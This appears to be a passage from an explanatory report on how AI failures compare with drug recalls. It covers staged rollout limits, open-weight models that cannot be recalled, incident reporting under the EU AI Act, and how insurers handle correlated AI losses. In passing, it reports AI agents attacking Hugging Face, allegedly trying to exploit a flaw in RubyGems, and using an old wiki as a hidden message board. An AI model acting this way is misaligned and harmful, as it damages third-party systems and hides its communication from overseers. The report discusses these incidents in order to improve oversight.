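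Limiting how many copies can act at once helps even if nobody has foreseen the trigger. Suppose the company lets its copies take irreversible actions in turns, a tenth at a time. When the trigger arises, about 30 copies in the first group fail and users send about three reports. The second group brings the total to about six reports, which is enough for the company to stop the rest. About 60 copies then fail instead of 300, if users report quickly and the company can act between turns.

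Such a limit slows legitimate work, and it could cause harm in an emergency, as the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. A company could reduce these problems by limiting only actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing code or transferring money.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

All of these remedies depend on the developer controlling the servers that run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and people can then run the model on their own computers without further contact with the developer. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't delete the old copies and may not know who has them.

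Drug recalls are also incomplete, because some patients keep the tablets they have. But a batch contains a fixed number of tablets, which people use up or throw away. Model weights don't run out, and anyone who has them can copy them. If someone has fine-tuned the model, the developer's correction would not fit their version without further work.

Open weights have some compensating advantages. Outside researchers can reproduce a failure without the developer's help, even years later. A bad update also won't reach everyone at once, because users update when they choose. But the developer usually can't see what users' copies do, so it relies on users to report failures, much as a drug company relies on reports of drug reactions.

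### Reporting AI incidents

No reporting system for AI incidents yet resembles the one for drugs. By July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

The EU's AI Act imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the law classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents and the measures taken in response to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

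Article 73 will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how this should work. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* explains that serious incidents under the draft include a death, serious damage to health or property, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

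The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent developers its first binding requests for information, which included questions about how they monitor models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Companies have not reported every known incident. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* revealed in September 2026 that the company had filed no formal report about another case, in which its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers made that case public and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the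 allegation.

OpenAI also did not publicly disclose an episode in which its agents used an old German wiki as a message board. Researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the omission and later that month announced a new internal framework for reporting such behaviour sooner.

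These omissions may not have broken the law, because the EU AI Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but future incidents may not be. A high threshold is a particular problem for early warning. Agents that leave each other messages on a wiki may do little harm, but a timely report could have drawn attention to the behaviour that later helped hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face.

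Members of the public have a more limited way to report AI failures. The AI Office's complaints tool collects a description of the incident and the country where it happened, but it accepts only suspected violations of the AI Act and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A patient, by contrast, can report a rash without claiming that the drug company broke the law.

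To reproduce a failure, an investigator needs the exact version of the weights, the system prompt, the rest of the context, the settings and any tool results. The draft form for high-risk systems has a section for data about the system, but a product name alone would not be enough, because the company may change the weights or instructions behind it. Public accounts vary in how they identify the model. Anthropic named the models in its incidents, whereas OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model in that attack only as an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

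Drug records can have a similar gap, such as the missing lot numbers in the St. Louis heparin study. For AI, a company could record the model version automatically, but sharing the full context is harder because it may contain a customer's private files.

### What insurers have said

Insurers have to set a price before the failures happen, and they may learn little about a shared trigger from past claims. In the example above, there is a 69% chance of no claims in the first year.

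Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon thinks the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's faulty agent, but not a failure at an AI provider that caused a thousand such losses at once. At $400 million each, a thousand losses would total $400 billion.

Some insurers have responded by trying to exclude AI from ordinary policies. WR Berkley proposed excluding any claim resulting from AI use, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. AIG also sought permission for exclusions but told regulators it had no immediate plans to use them. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording available for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's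 *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

Many older insurance policies don't mention or exclude AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), working with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in such policies and is largely unpriced. It also estimated that an AI catastrophe would cause around $100 billion in direct damage. But AIUC has a commercial interest in AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry see the warnings as exaggerated and part of a campaign to sell new products.

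Specialised cover exists, but the amounts are small compared with these losses. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone offered it. Anthropic warned in its stock market prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

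Even when an insurance policy covers AI failures, it may be unclear how much the insurer must pay for a cluster of them. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan note that losses from one systemic fault could count as one claim, with a single limit and deductible, or as many separate claims. Suppose 300 clients of a firm each lose $20,000, and the firm's policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit for each claim. If the losses count as one claim, the insurer pays $1 million. If they count as 300 claims, and the policy has no overall limit, the insurer pays $3 million. If each client instead loses $8,000, the insurer still pays $1 million for one claim but nothing for 300, because each loss is below the deductible.

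These statements and exclusions show that insurers take correlated losses seriously, but they are weak evidence of how likely those losses are. The lawsuits insurers cite are individual cases, such as a solar company's claim for at least $110 million over false statements in a Google AI summary.

Research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen found that losses can spread even when an insurer's customers use different AI providers, so insurers also can't assume that a mix of providers keeps them safe (Rosanes, 2026, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*).
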